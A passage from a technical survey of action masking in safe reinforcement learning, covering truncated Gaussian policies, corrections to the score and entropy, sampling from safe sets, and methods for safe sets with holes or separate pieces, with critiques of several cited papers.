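$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int_{\mathcal{A}_\varphi}\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,da'=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

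The correct score is therefore the raw score minus its average over the truncated policy. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score with respect to the mean becomes

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}-\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma^2}=\frac{a-m}{\sigma^2}$$

where $m$ is the average executed action. In the steering example, with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a safe range from −0.4 to 0.4, $m$ is 0.04. If steering at 0.1 turns out well, the mean should go up, because 0.1 is above the average executed action. The raw score would lower it, because 0.1 is below 0.2.

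### What happens without the correction

In 2024, Stolz and colleagues derived the correct score, but they could compute only $Z_\theta$ numerically, not its gradient. They therefore treated $Z_\theta$ as a constant and trained PPO with the raw score instead. They called this a substantial simplification and suspected it was why their truncated policies learned slightly more slowly than policies trained with the other masks.

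The error can be large. Suppose the policy is a standard normal distribution and the safe actions run from 1 to 2. The safe set then holds 13.6% of the probability, and the average executed action is 1.38. For an action of 1.2, the correct score is 1.2 − 1.38 = −0.18, but the shortcut gives +1.2. If 1.2 was a good action, the shortcut raises the policy's mean when the correct update would lower it.

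Raising the mean to 0.5 lowers the truncated density at 1.2 from 1.43 to 1.29. The raw Gaussian density there rises from 0.19 to 0.31, but the probability of the whole safe set rises by a larger factor, from 0.14 to 0.24.

The formula for the score in the later paper on truncated distributions by Stolz and colleagues has a misprint. It subtracts the gradient of $Z_\theta$ instead of the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$. In the example, the misprinted formula gives 1.2 − 0.19 = 1.01, which still has the wrong sign.

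The shortcut also makes the average gradient depend on the baseline. Policy gradient methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, from each return to reduce noise. This leaves the average gradient unchanged if the score averages zero, as the correct score always does. The shortcut's score averages 1.38 in the example. Suppose every safe action earns a return of 10, so there is nothing to learn. The correct gradient then averages zero with any baseline. The shortcut's gradient averages 13.8 without a baseline, 1.38 with a baseline of 9, and −1.38 with a baseline of 11, and it averages zero only if the baseline is exactly 10.

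The shortcut would therefore also be right on average if the advantages were exact, because exact advantages average zero in every state. Individual updates would still have the wrong sign, but the errors would cancel out. In practice, the critic that supplies the baseline is a network still in training, and its errors don't cancel. The shortcut causes a second problem in PPO, which reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far the probability of an action may change. When the mean goes from 0 to 0.5, the raw density at 1.2 increases by 61% while the truncated density decreases by 10%, so an algorithm that uses the raw density would limit the wrong change.

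### Drawing actions from the safe set

The simplest way to sample from a truncated policy is *rejection sampling*, which draws from the raw policy until an action is safe. This takes $1/Z_\theta$ draws on average, or about two in the steering example and seven for the range from 1 to 2. The safe set can have any shape, because the method only has to test whether each drawn action is safe.

In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) combine rejection sampling with SAC. They warn that the sampler can get stuck early in training, when a randomly initialised policy may give the acceptable actions almost no probability. To prevent this, they record each rejected action as an imaginary step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty, which teaches the policy to propose acceptable actions. In their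 tests, between 72% and nearly 100% of the actions proposed by trained policies were acceptable, depending on the task.

The acceptance rate can also fall later in training if nothing counteracts it. Suppose the best steering value is 0.4, at the edge of the safe range. Training can then push the mean beyond the edge, because that concentrates the executed actions near 0.4. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average executed action is still only 0.27, but rejection sampling needs about 1,500 draws per action.

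*Hit-and-run* is a random walk that never leaves the safe set. At each step it does the following:

1. Choose a random direction from the current point.
2. Find the two points where the line in that direction leaves the safe set.
3. Draw the next point from the policy's distribution along the segment between them.

The last step is easy because a Gaussian restricted to a line is a one-dimensional Gaussian. After enough steps, the position is nearly independent of the starting point, and its distribution is close to the truncated policy.

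In 2024, Stolz and colleagues used $N^3$ steps for $N$ action dimensions, or 8 steps in two dimensions, 64 in four and 216 in six. If the safe set is a zonotope, each boundary point requires a linear program, so a single action for their walking robot, which has six action dimensions, took 432 linear programs. Training with the distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 21 minutes without a mask, and they left this mask out of that experiment.

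Taking exactly $N^3$ steps is a rule of thumb, because the theorem behind it only gives the growth with dimension up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, proves that the growth is only about quadratic if the set is equally spread out in all directions and the walk starts from a distribution that isn't too far from the target. The proof covers uniform distributions and ones whose density changes exponentially in one direction. It does not cover Gaussians, so it only suggests that a truncated policy could need fewer steps. Older bounds that Zhang cites also grow with the square of the ratio between the radii of a ball around the set and a ball inside it. A long, thin safe set, like the diagonal strip for a drone's coupled thrusts, can therefore need many more steps unless the program rescales it first.

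For safe sets with flat sides, *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016) gives an alternative method that draws exact, independent samples. The method also accepts or rejects draws, but it first tilts the sampling distribution towards the allowed region, finding the best tilt by solving an optimisation problem.

In their later paper, Stolz and colleagues combine the two simpler methods. Their sampler tries rejection up to 100 times and switches to hit-and-run if no draw was safe. The switch becomes common when the safe set holds around 1% of the probability:

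| Probability of the safe set | Average draws with pure rejection | Chance that 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% |

They compared the samplers on random Gaussians truncated to random polytopes in two to six dimensions. They made each polytope by cutting the box $[-1, 1]^d$ with between $d$ and $4d$ random half-spaces, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They report 6,000 cases in total, although 1,000 for each of the five dimensions makes 5,000. Hit-and-run had by far the highest median time, but its times varied little. Rejection was usually fast but occasionally extremely slow. The hybrid avoided the slow cases and also had a lower median time in the lower dimensions.

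The hybrid's running time has a predictable upper limit only for convex safe sets, because Stolz and colleagues use hit-and-run only on those. If training moves the policy's mean far outside the safe set, most actions will need the slow method after 100 failed draws.

### Exact formulas for boxes

All of this becomes easy if the safe set is an axis-aligned box and the policy's action dimensions are independent, as they usually are in PPO and SAC. Each dimension is then a separate one-dimensional problem. Let the safe range in one dimension be $[l,u]$, and measure its limits in standard deviations from the mean: $l'=(l-\mu)/\sigma$ and $u'=(u-\mu)/\sigma$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$ for its density, the normalising constant is

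$$Z=\Phi(u')-\Phi(l')$$

The constants of the separate dimensions multiply. Standard software can differentiate this expression, so the missing term in the score costs almost nothing.

The *entropy*, which measures how random the policy is, also has a closed form:

$$\mathcal{H}=\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)+\log Z-\frac{u'\phi(u')-l'\phi(l')}{2Z}$$

The policy's total entropy is the sum of the entropies of the separate dimensions. SAC needs this total because its objective rewards randomness. For the standard normal distribution cut to [1, 2], the entropy is −0.08, close to the maximum of 0 that a uniform distribution on that range would have.

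Using the raw log-probability instead would distort the objective. The average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the executed actions is 1.91, which is the true entropy plus $-\log Z$. The $-\log Z$ term grows as the mean moves away from the safe set, from 2.0 at a mean of 0 to 10.4 at a mean of −3. An uncorrected entropy bonus therefore favours policies that put most of their probability on unsafe actions.

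Sampling from a box needs neither rejection nor a random walk. The program draws a number $y$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$a=\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(l')+y\,Z\big)$$

in each dimension. For evaluation, the most probable safe action is the mean, or the nearest limit if the mean lies outside the range.

### Approximating other convex sets with boxes

For other convex safe sets, Stolz and colleagues keep the box formulas but use them only as an approximation in the learning step. The agent still draws its actions from the exact polytope, so a poor approximation can spoil the learning but not the safety. They test three versions:

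- The inner approximation uses the largest box that fits inside the safe set.
- The outer approximation uses the smallest box that contains it.
- The combined approximation averages the values from the two boxes, with weight $1-1/2^d$ on the inner one and $1/2^d$ on the outer one in $d$ dimensions.

The weight on the outer box shrinks quickly because a convex set tends to fill less of its surrounding box as the number of dimensions grows.

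The true normalising constant lies between the values for the inner and outer boxes, since a region holds at least as much probability as any region inside it. Stolz and colleagues claim the same for the entropy, but the theorem they cite is about one-dimensional intervals, and the claim can fail in two dimensions. If the policy's mean lies far beyond the tip of a triangular safe set, nearly all the probability within the triangle lies near the tip. The policy cut off at the edges of a box in the wide part of the triangle then has a higher entropy than the policy cut off at the edges of the whole triangle.

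The diamond-shaped safe set from the quadrotor example shows how the approximations behave. It contains the actions whose sum and difference are both at most 2 in magnitude. Let the policy have a mean of (2, 0), at the right-hand corner, and a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions. The last column gives the value of the first coordinate at which the score changes sign, which is what determines the direction of an update:

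| Method | Normalising constant | Score changes sign at |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Inner box | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Outer box | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Combined | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| No correction | not used | 2.00 |

All three approximations are much closer to the true score than the uncorrected score is, which has the wrong sign for every action between 0.89 and 2. The outer box gives a less accurate normalising constant $Z$ than the inner box, but a more accurate location for the score's change of sign. Learning depends on the gradient of $\log Z$, which can be inaccurate even when the estimate of $Z$ is good.

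On the random polytopes, Stolz and colleagues measured only the error in $Z$. The combined approximation had the lowest median error in every dimension, and the outer box had the highest in three dimensions and above.

For each state, the outer box requires solving $2d$ linear programs, and the inner box requires solving one cone program. Neither box depends on the policy, so the training code can compute them once and store them with the recorded experience.

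### Estimating the correction from samples

The gradient that Stolz and colleagues called intractable in 2024 can also be estimated without boxes. Since $\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta$ is an average over the truncated policy, sampling one more safe action from that policy gives an unbiased estimate. If $a$ is the executed action and $a'$ is a second, independent draw from the same truncated Gaussian, $(a-a')/\sigma^2$ equals the correct score on average. Averaging over several extra draws reduces the noise.

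*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea for a different problem, recovering the mean and covariance of a Gaussian when only the samples inside some region are visible. The method gets the extra draws by rejection sampling and only needs to test whether a point is in the region, which doesn't have to be convex. Like any method based on rejection, it must keep the region's probability from becoming too small, because otherwise it would reject most of its draws.

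Some algorithms need the value of $Z_\theta$ as well as its gradient. Counting how many raw draws are safe is a poor way to estimate this value when it is small. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% takes around 100,000 draws. In *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints*, Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019) move the flat sides of the region outwards until half the draws lie inside. They then sample from this larger region and move the sides inwards until half of the new samples remain, repeating this step until they reach the original region. A probability of 0.001 takes about ten rounds. With the sequence of regions fixed, they draw fresh samples to estimate the fraction that survives each round. The logarithms of these fractions add up to an estimate of $\log Z_\theta$, which avoids rounding problems even when the probability is extremely small.

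Gessner and colleagues' sampler moves along ellipses instead of straight lines. A closed formula gives the points where an ellipse crosses the flat sides of the safe set, so every sample lies in the set. They also use the samples to compute derivatives of the set's probability. This takes more computation per state than a box formula, and successive samples depend on each other, but the estimate is for the actual safe set rather than a box.

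### Differentiating through the sampled action

SAC also needs the sampled action to be a differentiable function of the policy's parameters and some independent noise, because its policy update passes the critic's gradient back through the action to those parameters. For an untruncated Gaussian, this *reparameterisation* is $a=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the mean rises by 0.1 while $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ stay the same, the action also rises by 0.1.

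For a box, the sampling formula above already has the required form, with $y$ as the noise. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, show how to get its derivative from the truncated cumulative distribution function $F_m$ without inverting it:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{\partial F_m(a)/\partial\mu}{\pi_m(a)}$$

For the standard normal distribution cut to [1, 2], the derivative of the action with respect to the mean is only 0.06 at $a=1.2$, so if the mean goes up by 0.1, the same $y$ gives an action of about 1.206. At the edges, the derivative is zero because the limits of the safe range don't move with the policy.

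For hit-and-run, Stolz and colleagues write the action as

$$a=\mu+L\tilde\varepsilon,\qquad \Sigma=LL^\top$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian truncated to the set obtained by shifting the safe set by $-\mu$ and multiplying it by $L^{-1}$. They prove that the resulting actions have the right distribution. They can train SAC with polytopes as safe sets because software can differentiate the formula for $a$ while holding $\tilde\varepsilon$ fixed.

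But $\tilde\varepsilon$ depends on the policy, because the set to which it is truncated moves whenever $\mu$ or $L$ changes. Holding $\tilde\varepsilon$ fixed makes the action's derivative with respect to the mean equal to 1, so raising the mean by 0.1 would move an action from 1.95 to 2.05, outside the safe range. The average executed action in the example actually changes by only 0.073 per unit change in the mean. For a critic with a constant slope, the computed gradient is therefore 14 times too large. If the critic rises steeply just inside the edge and then declines gently, the gradient can even have the wrong sign.

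Rejection sampling has the same problem. Stolz and colleagues treat an accepted draw as an ordinary reparameterised sample. *Reparameterization Gradients through Acceptance-Rejection Sampling Algorithms* (Naesseth, Ruiz and colleagues, 2016) shows that this leaves out a correction term, because the parameters affect which noise values are accepted. A hard edge adds another term, for the probability that enters or leaves the safe set there. Weighting the correct score by the critic's value, instead of following the critic's slope, avoids both terms but makes the gradient noisier.

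The biased version may still be useful because it moves the mean toward higher critic values, even when the mean is far outside the safe set and the correct gradient is tiny. SAC learned with it in the experiments.

### Training with and without the correction

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on three tasks, with ten runs for each combination of algorithm and method. Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D extend the earlier task with the round obstacle to several obstacles in two and three dimensions. The agent's reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. On every other step, the reward is the decrease in its distance to the goal, minus 1. In Quadrotor, the 2D quadrotor has to hold a target state despite disturbances.

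They represented the safe sets as boxes or polytopes. For boxes, they compared the exact formulas with the uncorrected log-probability and entropy of the raw policy. For polytopes, they compared the three box approximations with the uncorrected values:

| Task | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker-2D | Outer approximation best; inner, combined and exact boxes also good; both uncorrected versions struggle | Same pattern as PPO |
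| Seeker-3D | Outer approximation clearly ahead of inner and combined; uncorrected versions fail | Same pattern, with the highest returns of all for the outer approximation |
| Quadrotor | Exact boxes best; uncorrected polytopes slightly better than the approximations; uncorrected boxes fail after early progress | Exact boxes and inner approximation best; uncorrected polytopes stop improving; uncorrected boxes learn nothing |

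The comparison between exact and uncorrected boxes is the most informative, because the two versions have the same safe sets and differ only in the log-probability and entropy. The exact version performed better on all three tasks with both algorithms. The comparison between boxes and polytopes is harder to interpret, because a polytope also leaves the agent more actions.

Exact boxes succeeded on Quadrotor, which also suggests that their shape alone did not make the 2024 computation infeasible for this drone.

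Stolz and colleagues give two reasons why the uncorrected versions do badly. First, a gradient that ignores the normalising constant may point in the wrong direction, as it does for the action of 1.2. Second, they think the gradient can be small because truncated policies often execute actions that are very improbable under the raw policy. For a Gaussian mean, however, such actions make the gradient large, because the raw score grows with the distance from the mean. If the mean is −3 and the safe range is [1, 2], the raw score of 1.2 is 4.2, while the correct score is −0.02. Updates that are far too large therefore seem a more likely cause of failure than small ones.

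Agents trained with the outer approximation often learned best even though it estimates $Z$ least accurately, which is harder to explain. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability when the safe set holds very little probability, where overestimating $Z$ helps. For example, if the safe range lies between six and seven standard deviations above the mean, $\Phi(u')$ and $\Phi(l')$ both round to 1 in single precision, so $Z$ comes out as 0 and its logarithm as minus infinity. Stolz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the outer box may have had the better gradient in these tasks. Training with an estimator that computes $\log Z$ directly, such as the one by Gessner and colleagues, would help to distinguish these explanations.

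Stolz and colleagues don't explain why the uncorrected polytopes did slightly better than the approximations with PPO on Quadrotor. Boxes fit this drone's safe sets badly, so a correction based on a box could be about as wrong as no correction. The researchers also tuned the learning rates and other hyperparameters for ordinary PPO and SAC and then reused them for every truncated version, so small differences between the versions could reflect how well each one suited those settings.

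## What can be done when the safe set has holes or separate pieces?

With an obstacle ahead, the steering example has two separate ranges of safe values, from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.4 to 1. Suppose a mask turns a raw action of −1 into −0.5 and a raw action of 1 into 0.7. If the mask is continuous, then as the raw action rises from −1 to 1, the executed action passes through every value between −0.5 and 0.7, including 0, which steers the car into the obstacle.

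The same argument works in any number of dimensions. A straight line joins any two raw actions in a box, and a continuous mask maps that line to an unbroken path of executed actions. If the path starts in one piece of the safe set and ends in another, it has to leave the safe set on the way. A continuous mask that never produces an unsafe action can therefore reach only one piece. This holds for the ray mask, the gauge map, the generator mask and a standard neural network, however long the network is trained.

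A network can make the crossing steep. If its output climbs from −0.3 to 0.4 while the raw action goes from 0 to 0.01, only 0.5% of the raw range maps into the gap. But the slope there is 70, so a tiny change in the raw action switches the car from one side to the other. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) warns that such transitions could make deterministic policies harder to train.

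A hole in the safe set is easier to handle than a gap between separate pieces. If the safe set is a ring, one raw coordinate can set the angle, from −180 to 180 degrees, and the other can set the distance from the centre. This mask is continuous and reaches every point of the ring, but it isn't one-to-one where the ends of the angle range meet, because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction. A continuous one-to-one mask on a box can cover all but a thin cut of the ring.

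### Policies that have to jump

The gap also matters when the state changes, because a deterministic policy network is a continuous function of the state. If it steers left when the car is on the left of the road and right when the car is on the right, it steers straight ahead at some position in between.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove two theorems in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that no continuous policy can produce all the best routes if those routes pass an obstacle on both sides, so that together they enclose it. A continuous policy can still be safe by always passing on the same side, but some of its routes will be longer than necessary.

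The second theorem describes tasks that no continuous policy can solve. Suppose the starting positions form a closed loop around an obstacle, and the agent has to reach a goal region without holes by a fixed time. Under a continuous policy with continuous dynamics, nearby starting points stay near each other, so the loop remains closed as its points move. If the agent reached the goal safely from every start, the loop would end up in the goal region, where it could shrink to a point. But a loop around an obstacle can't shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, so from at least one starting position the agent must collide or miss the goal.

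The theorems don't support the abstract's stronger claim that a feasible policy must jump whenever the safe states surround a hole. A car that always starts behind the obstacle can pass it on the left every time, as one of the paper's illustrations shows.

Zou and colleagues trained a simulated car to pass a stationary obstacle, then started it at the centre of the road and 1 centimetre to either side. The continuous policy interpolated between steering left and steering right instead of settling on one side, and it violated the safety limits. Its average return during training had been about as high as that of the policy that could jump between the two, because random starting positions almost never fall in such a narrow band. A continuous policy also drove a real mobile robot into an obstacle when the robot started in the middle.

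Their alternative is a policy network that outputs several Gaussians and a probability for each. At test time the agent executes the mean of the most probable Gaussian, so the action jumps when a different Gaussian becomes the most probable. This removes the need to cross the gap. The policy avoided the obstacle in the reported tests, but nothing checks its actions, so a hard safety guarantee would still require a mask.

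### Non-convex sets that a ray mask can cover

Some non-convex sets need no special treatment, because the ray mask only needs a star-shaped safe set, one in which the straight line from the centre to any safe action stays inside the set. The ray mask can therefore cover the square with the round bite exactly, for example from the centre (−0.5, 0). A line from this centre that just touches the obstacle does so at $x=1.05$, beyond the edge of the action range, so any ray that enters the obstacle leaves the square before it could come out on the other side. The mask turns a raw action of (1, 0) into (0.7, 0) and leaves (1, 0.6) unchanged. It keeps all the safe actions, compared with 89% for the half-plane.

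The position of the centre determines whether rays from it can reach every safe action. On the horizontal axis, any centre with $x\le-0.05$ works. From (0.5, 0), the grazing line touches the obstacle at $x=0.84$, and the obstacle blocks the rays to safe moves such as (1, 0.48). The mask can still be safe if it stops each ray at the first edge, but it then excludes the blocked actions.

No centre works for a set with a hole, because from any centre, some ray enters the hole and comes out into safe actions on the far side. If the set has two separate pieces, the mask covers at most the piece that contains the centre.

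The remaining difficulty is finding the first edge in each direction. For a round obstacle and an agent that chooses its own displacement, this means solving a quadratic equation. For a drone, the verification procedure would have to prove that every action along the ray is safe up to that edge, which may make it much harder to build than a procedure for a convex region.

### Keeping one piece, or letting the agent choose

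The simplest way to handle separate pieces is to keep one and discard the rest. All the masks for convex sets then work, and their guarantees still hold.

The drawback is that a fixed rule decides which way to go. It may exclude the best action or change its choice halfway through a manoeuvre. The program can prevent needless switching by remembering the chosen side, provided the policy and critic receive this choice as part of the state. But the program must still be able to change sides when necessary, because a safe action guarantees only that some safe action will exist at the next step, possibly on the other side.

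The agent can make the choice itself if its policy has a discrete part and a continuous part. Stolz and colleagues mention such hybrid methods as future work for safe sets with several pieces. In the steering example, a hybrid policy could work like this:

1. The network outputs a probability for each piece, and the agent draws one.
2. The network also outputs a mean and standard deviation for each piece, and the agent draws a raw action $a$ from the Gaussian for the chosen piece, clipped to between −1 and 1.
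3. A rescaling mask for that piece produces the executed action, $-0.65+0.35a$ on the left or $0.7+0.3a$ on the right.

A policy can first choose piece $i$ with probability $p_i(s)$ and then sample $a$ from that piece's Gaussian, $\pi_i(a\mid s)$. This avoids the connectedness problem because the set of choices is itself in two pieces. The log-probability of the choice is $\log p_i(s)+\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$, and its gradient is the correct score if the clipping and masks are treated as part of the environment.

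The pieces need stable labels, because if "piece 1" meant left in one state and right in the next, the network would have to learn two unrelated behaviours for the same output. When a piece disappears, an ordinary discrete mask can set its probability to zero. The method suits tasks with few obstacles within reach, because the safe set then has few pieces.

### Truncating to a union of boxes

Truncation can handle separate pieces without a discrete output. In their paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues work out the case in which the safe set is a union of boxes that don't overlap. Let $Z_i$ be the probability that the raw policy gives to box $i$, and $Z$ the sum over all boxes. The truncated policy is a weighted mixture of the policies truncated to each box:

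$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a\mid s),\qquad w_i=\frac{Z_i}{Z}$$

Suppose the steering policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The left interval then contains 25.2% of the area under the bell curve and the right interval contains 18.9%, so the weights are 0.57 and 0.43. To draw an action, the program picks an interval with these probabilities and then samples within it as it would for a single box.

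The entropy has two parts, the uncertainty about which box the action comes from and the average uncertainty within the boxes:

$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_i w_i\log w_i+\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{H}_i$$

In the example, the first part is 0.68, and the entropies $\mathcal{H}_i$ of the two intervals are −0.47 and −0.61. The total is 0.15.

The formula that Stolz and colleagues print lacks the weight $w_i$ in the second sum, because their proof drops it in the last steps. It gives −0.40 for the example. A simpler case shows the error. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0, and treating the interval as two halves shouldn't change that. The correct formula gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, but the printed one gives 0.69 − 1.39 = −0.69.

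The truncated policy can switch from one safe interval to the other as the network's mean moves continuously across the gap, without ever executing an action inside the gap. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.2, the weight of the right interval rises from 0.43 to 0.66. The switch is much sharper with a standard deviation of 0.1, where a mean of 0 puts 98% of the executed actions on the left and a mean of 0.1 puts 98% on the right.

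The most probable safe action, which the agent executes at test time, also jumps from −0.3 to 0.4 when the mean passes 0.05.

A single Gaussian limits what the policy can represent because it has only one peak. If steering values of −0.6 and 0.7 are both good and all others are worse, the Gaussian cannot peak at both. A hybrid policy can learn a separate peak for each piece of the safe set.

SAC has a further problem with separate pieces because its policy update uses the critic's slope at the sampled action. Suppose the critic's value is 1 for every action in the right piece and 0 for every action in the left piece. The slope is then zero at every safe action, so the gradient is zero too, even though moving the policy's mean from 0 to 0.2 would raise the average value from 0.43 to 0.66. PPO avoids this problem because it weights the gradient of each action's log-probability by that action's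 advantage, which doesn't require the critic's slope.

These properties follow from the formulas, and Stolz and colleagues leave the training of agents with unions of boxes to future work.

### Trying actions until one passes

Rejection sampling works when the safe set has separate pieces because it only tests individual actions. Hung and colleagues record penalised imaginary steps for rejected actions, which also removes the need for the normalising constant. The agent proposes an action, stays where it is if the test rejects it, and tries again. The actions it executes therefore follow the truncated policy, but every proposal, accepted or not, comes from the raw policy. If the learner treats each proposal as a separate step, the raw log-probability is the correct one.

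Hung and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the original task remains optimal in the extended one, whatever the relative weight of reward and penalty. A rejected proposal uses up a step and gives no reward, so a policy that avoids rejections can't do worse. This argument relies on rewards between 0 and 1. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a rejected action with a reward of 0 would let the agent pause without that loss, unless the penalty outweighs the benefit.

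The penalty weight still affects how well the agent learns. If it is too small, the acceptance rate stays low, and if it is too large, the policy becomes too conservative. Hung and colleagues therefore give the weight to the network as an input and train a single policy for all weights. On two simulated robots, versions trained with one fixed weight did not achieve both high reward and a high acceptance rate.

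In the paper's experiments, the method in most cases needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the alternatives, which correct actions by optimisation. It took 57 seconds to choose a million actions for a simulated running robot, while the other four methods took 180 to 254 seconds.

Only actions that pass the test reach the environment, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the test. But repeated rejections can take too long for a moving car. Hung and colleagues fall back on projection when they test their agents. For non-convex sets, Stolz and colleagues recommend limiting the number of draws and using a fallback action known to be safe, although this biases the policy.

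### Learning the shape of the set

Other methods first train a network to turn simple inputs into acceptable actions. The agent then learns a policy that chooses the network's input, much as the policy chooses generator coordinates in the generator mask.

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) uses a *normalising flow*, a network built from steps that each have an exact inverse. Each step leaves some coordinates unchanged, and shifts and stretches the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged coordinates and the state. The training data are random acceptable actions, which the researchers collect by simulating a particle that bounces around inside the acceptable region. Collecting a million actions this way takes up to five minutes. For one robot arm, only 3.9% of uniformly drawn actions would have been acceptable.

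Two numbers describe how good a flow is. Accuracy is the share of its outputs that are acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable actions that it can produce:

| Task | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 87.89% | 81.61% |
| Walker2D (walking robot) | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bike sharing (distributing 150 bikes) | 85.56% | 82.35% |

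So the flow produces some unacceptable actions and misses some acceptable ones. A solver projects each unacceptable action onto the acceptable set before it reaches the environment.

Collecting acceptable actions is hard if the region has a complicated shape. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this step. They train the flow on a measure of how far an action violates the constraints, $\mathrm{CV}(a,s)$, which is zero for acceptable actions. With $f$ for the flow, $z$ for its random input and $J$ for its Jacobian, the training loss is the average of

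$$1000\cdot\mathrm{CV}\big(f(z,s),s\big)-\log\big|\det J(z,s)\big|$$

The first term penalises outputs outside the region. The second rewards the flow for spreading its outputs, so that they fill the region instead of shrinking to a point.

The paper includes two non-convex tasks. In one, the robot arm's two actions must lie in a thin ring, $0.04\le a_1^2+a_2^2\le 0.05$, which covers 0.8% of the action range. In the other, three actions must lie in a thin spherical shell. The table shows the percentage of actions during training that violated the constraints before correction:

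| Set of acceptable actions | Projection (DDPG) | FlowPG | Flow trained on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 98.15 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| Spherical shell | 74.10 | 32.29 | 2.18 |
| Disc | 82.51 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Half Cheetah's power limit | 73.57 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

On the ring and the shell, the new method also ran about ten times faster than methods that call a solver for most actions. The result for the ring is consistent with its topology, because a flow can cover nearly all of a ring by leaving out a thin cut.

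FlowPG's 61% on Half Cheetah is surprising because the earlier paper reported 97% accuracy for this robot. One likely reason is that accuracy is averaged over random inputs, while a trained policy picks the inputs that earn the most reward. If the flow is wrong on those inputs, most of the executed actions need correction. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Neither the ring nor the shell has separate pieces, so these results don't show that flows can handle a gap. The loss above may even favor a flow that leaves out a piece. In the steering example, leaving out the right interval would raise the average loss by only $\log(1.3/0.7)\approx0.62$. Spreading 1% of the outputs over the gap would raise it by about 1.7, if $\mathrm{CV}$ is the distance to the nearest safe value. A flow that can't keep the share of its outputs in the gap below roughly 0.4% therefore gets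 a lower loss by covering only the left interval.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) constructs the steps of the flow analytically from the constraints instead of learning them. This removes the training error, but a flow with continuous steps still can't cover two separate pieces.

In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary network without an inverse. They first train this network, the *feasibility policy*, to produce all acceptable actions with equal probability, using only a test of whether an action is acceptable. During this training, they add random noise to its outputs to find acceptable actions that it doesn't yet produce. A second policy, trained with PPO or SAC, then learns the task by choosing the feasibility policy's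 input.

*Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, an earlier paper on the same method, reports that the network reached all the separate sets of acceptable actions in robotic grasping experiments. Theile and colleagues measure the network's error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gave the best compromise between reaching every piece and avoiding unacceptable actions.

Theile and colleagues define a perfect feasibility policy as one that produces every acceptable action and no others. The connectedness argument rules this out for a continuous network when the set has separate pieces, so the learned policy has to be a compromise. They state that they aim to speed up learning, not to guarantee safety. They report that the method outperformed projection and penalty-based methods on a robot arm task and a path-planning task, especially when the feasibility test was only approximate.

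A learned map can still be part of a safe system if a sound test checks each output and a correction replaces those that fail. But the test must be correct for the real dynamics. When Brahmanage and colleagues used a learned linear model to set the constraints on actions, 12% of the episodes in one spaceship task and 11% in another ended in a violation, even after projection.

The methods differ in what they need to know about the safe set and in whether they keep a hard guarantee:

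| Method | What it needs | Reaches separate pieces? | Hard guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on one convex piece | one verified convex piece | no | yes |
| Ray mask on a non-convex set | the first edge in each direction | no | yes |
| Hybrid policy | verified convex pieces with stable labels | yes | yes |
| Truncation to boxes | verified boxes | yes | yes |
| Rejection sampling | a sound test for single actions | yes | yes, with a safe fallback if no draw passes |
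| Normalising flow | acceptable actions or a measure of violation | only by leaking into the gap | only with a sound test and a correction |
| Feasibility policy | a test for single actions | yes, but with some leakage | only with a sound test and a correction |
| Mixture of Gaussians without a mask | limits on the state | yes | no |

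## Which parts of a learning algorithm does a mask disturb?

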